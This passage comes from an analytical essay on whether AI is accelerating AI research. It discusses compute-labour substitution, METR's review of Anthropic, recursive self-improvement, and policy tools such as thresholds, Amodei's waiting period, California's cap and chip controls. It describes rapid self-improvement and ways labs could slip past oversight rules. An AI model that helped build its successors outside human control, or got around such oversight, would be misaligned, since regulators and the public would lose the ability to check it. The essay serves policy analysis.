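Barnett's figures exclude failed experiments, later tests on larger models, post-training, and secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They are good evidence that people can invent a useful method with few chips, but weaker evidence that people can pick it out from hundreds of bad ideas with so few. If a method's advantage appears only in large models, as the transformer's mostly did, a researcher with eight chips might discard it.

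Economists ask a related question, which is whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. A standard formula for research output, *Q*, is

$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. The equal weights are only for illustration. Suppose a lab uses AI to increase its labour tenfold while its chips stay the same. If ρ is 1, so that labour can fully replace compute, output rises 5.5-fold. If ρ is −1, it rises only 1.8-fold, and no amount of extra labour could ever more than double it.

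Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a formula of this kind to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In the basic version, compute and labour could replace each other. In the version that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, each was of little use without the other. Their data can't settle which version is right. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which is also the main gap in Barnett's evidence.

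### Feedback from AI to AI research

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and not because of faster growth in training compute, is newer evidence. In an informal poll, employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If compute limited research, one would expect a 12-fold rise in productivity to come with something like a doubling of progress. With ρ at −1, the formula gives a 1.8-fold rise in output. But the employees may have overestimated the help they got. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so the episode doesn't show how fast research would have gone with a fixed number of them.

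METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* lists three things that might slow this process but considers none decisive: software improvements getting harder to find, the time needed to retrain models, and the cost of experiments.

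Algorithmic progress speeds up only if research output grows faster than the amount of research each further gain requires. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also doubles research output, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If a shortage of chips for experiments means that output rises by only a third each time, the second takes 13.5 months and the third about 15. Labs with the same AI researchers could therefore see progress speed up or slow down, depending on how much their research relies on experiments.

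Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling in the pace of progress is too little evidence to tell compounding growth from a one-off gain.

### Matching the strategy to the problem

| Strategy | If smaller developers catch up | If leading labs advance without larger runs |
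|---|---|---|
| Lower compute thresholds | Works until training becomes too cheap to supervise | Brings more of the labs' models under the law |
| Triggers based on capability | Miss models that nobody tests | Work well if testers can see internal models |
| Security for algorithmic secrets | Delays developers who can't find the method themselves | Protects the lead but makes outside checks harder |
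| Limits on research | Have to cover very small computers | Easier, because there are few labs |
| Defences in society | Essential | Need to start before the method spreads |
| Limits on AI-led research | Little direct effect | Slow the source of new abilities |

Lawmakers can keep lowering a compute threshold if efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows at Scher's upper figure, within two years they would have to regulate anyone with $39,000 to spend, which no agency could do. A threshold would still help with large labs, because they are few and keep records.

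Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold that doesn't depend on a FLOP count. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. This is hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said that it meets the threshold. METR's range of 1.3- to 3-fold spans the required doubling, so a lab could be over the threshold for months before anyone could prove it. A law that used this kind of threshold should therefore set it low enough to leave time for disputes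 about whether a lab has met it.

Amodei wants labs to protect both their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Methods are harder to guard than weights. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes in a common format, and a security team can watch for a transfer that large, but an employee can remember a method and take it to another company. Competitors may also discover the method themselves, and Barnett's figures suggest that this can be cheap.

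Secrecy also makes oversight harder. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly on commercial grounds and partly because the details could show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Inspectors who work inside a lab and keep its secrets could reduce this problem, but the public would have to trust them.

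**Limits on research.** A government could give each research group a budget of operations, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, or limit the speed of the chips it owns. Barnett describes both, and suggests counters built into chips or a central register of chip locations. To stop more than about half of the improvements he studied, such rules would have had to cover groups with a single eight-chip server, which many universities and ordinary businesses own. Even then, people could have developed the improvements that need almost no compute, unless the government had also restricted what they could study or publish.

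Society can strengthen its defences without finding every small developer. Pilz and colleagues want leading labs to tell governments about dangerous abilities early and to use their best models defensively, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can. Something like this happened in late 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that American security agencies described recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that the government and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The details were still unclear to him when he wrote.

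This approach fails where attack is much easier than defence, which may be true of some biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues think governments should prepare to restrict the spread of AI capabilities that enable such attacks. If a small developer can achieve those capabilities for a few thousand dollars, the restrictions will probably fail, so slowing the labs that would discover the capabilities first becomes more valuable.

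### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Companies would embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

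Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The outline has five parts:

- Companies assess the risks when they train or start using a frontier model internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models and can block dangerous ones.
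- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until their safety measures have improved to match.

None of these depends on the size of a training run. The waiting period responds most directly to AI-led research. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days and compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

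Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to improve future ones. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company can still use the model for safety and security work during this period, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

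The length of the wait limits how many times a year a new model can help to build its successor. Even if research and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about 4 rounds a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 14-day wait 26. If each round made research 50 per cent faster, then after a year research could be at most 5 times as fast with the 90-day wait and 11 times with the 60-day wait. With the 14-day wait, the limit would be about 38,000 times, which is too high to matter in practice.

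The wait matters less when new models arrive more slowly. If a lab takes six months to produce each new model, a 90-day wait keeps the newest model out of research for half of that time, and a 14-day wait keeps it out for about 8 per cent. The lab can also keep using its previous model. Amodei's rule would therefore slow a rapid cycle of self-improvement but have little effect on research at today's pace.

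A lab could try to avoid the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, so that none counts as much more capable. Legislators could respond by comparing each model with the most recent one that completed a full waiting period.

Inspectors would also need to know which model did which research. The job records that Dean and Larsen proposed for verifying a slowdown could show this if companies added each model's name. AI systems that do research run on chips, so officials could still learn a lot from tracking inference compute after training compute became a poor guide.

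### California's proposed cap and the objections

California's recommendations of 18 November would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The Governor's announcement describes this as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Taken literally, that description wouldn't cover what METR found at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and most of the speed-up comes from AI assistance. A company could also avoid the cap by having one employee approve each step. The state would need to cap something it can measure, such as the share of research compute that AI agents use without supervision. The recommendations also call for transparency about automated research, which could provide the data for this.

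Some critics think slowing down isn't enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A waiting period would only delay such a system. The delay is useful only if safety researchers make progress during it, which Amodei's outline addresses by separately requiring safety measures to keep up with capability.

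The Greek site Infocom reports that President Trump has objected to strict AI rules in general because they could slow American progress and let China catch up. Parekh quotes Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If a 90-day wait delayed them by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since labs could continue working with their older models, but it would recur with each new generation.

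Amodei proposes preserving the lead by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and protecting the labs' secrets. Barnett's results cast doubt on part of this plan, because Chinese researchers already have enough chips to invent better algorithms. Chip controls should work better against AI-led research, which requires chips to run thousands of AI researchers as well as their experiments. The plan is therefore most likely to work if AI does the research and the compute it needs remains scarce, even though training compute no longer indicates how capable a model is.
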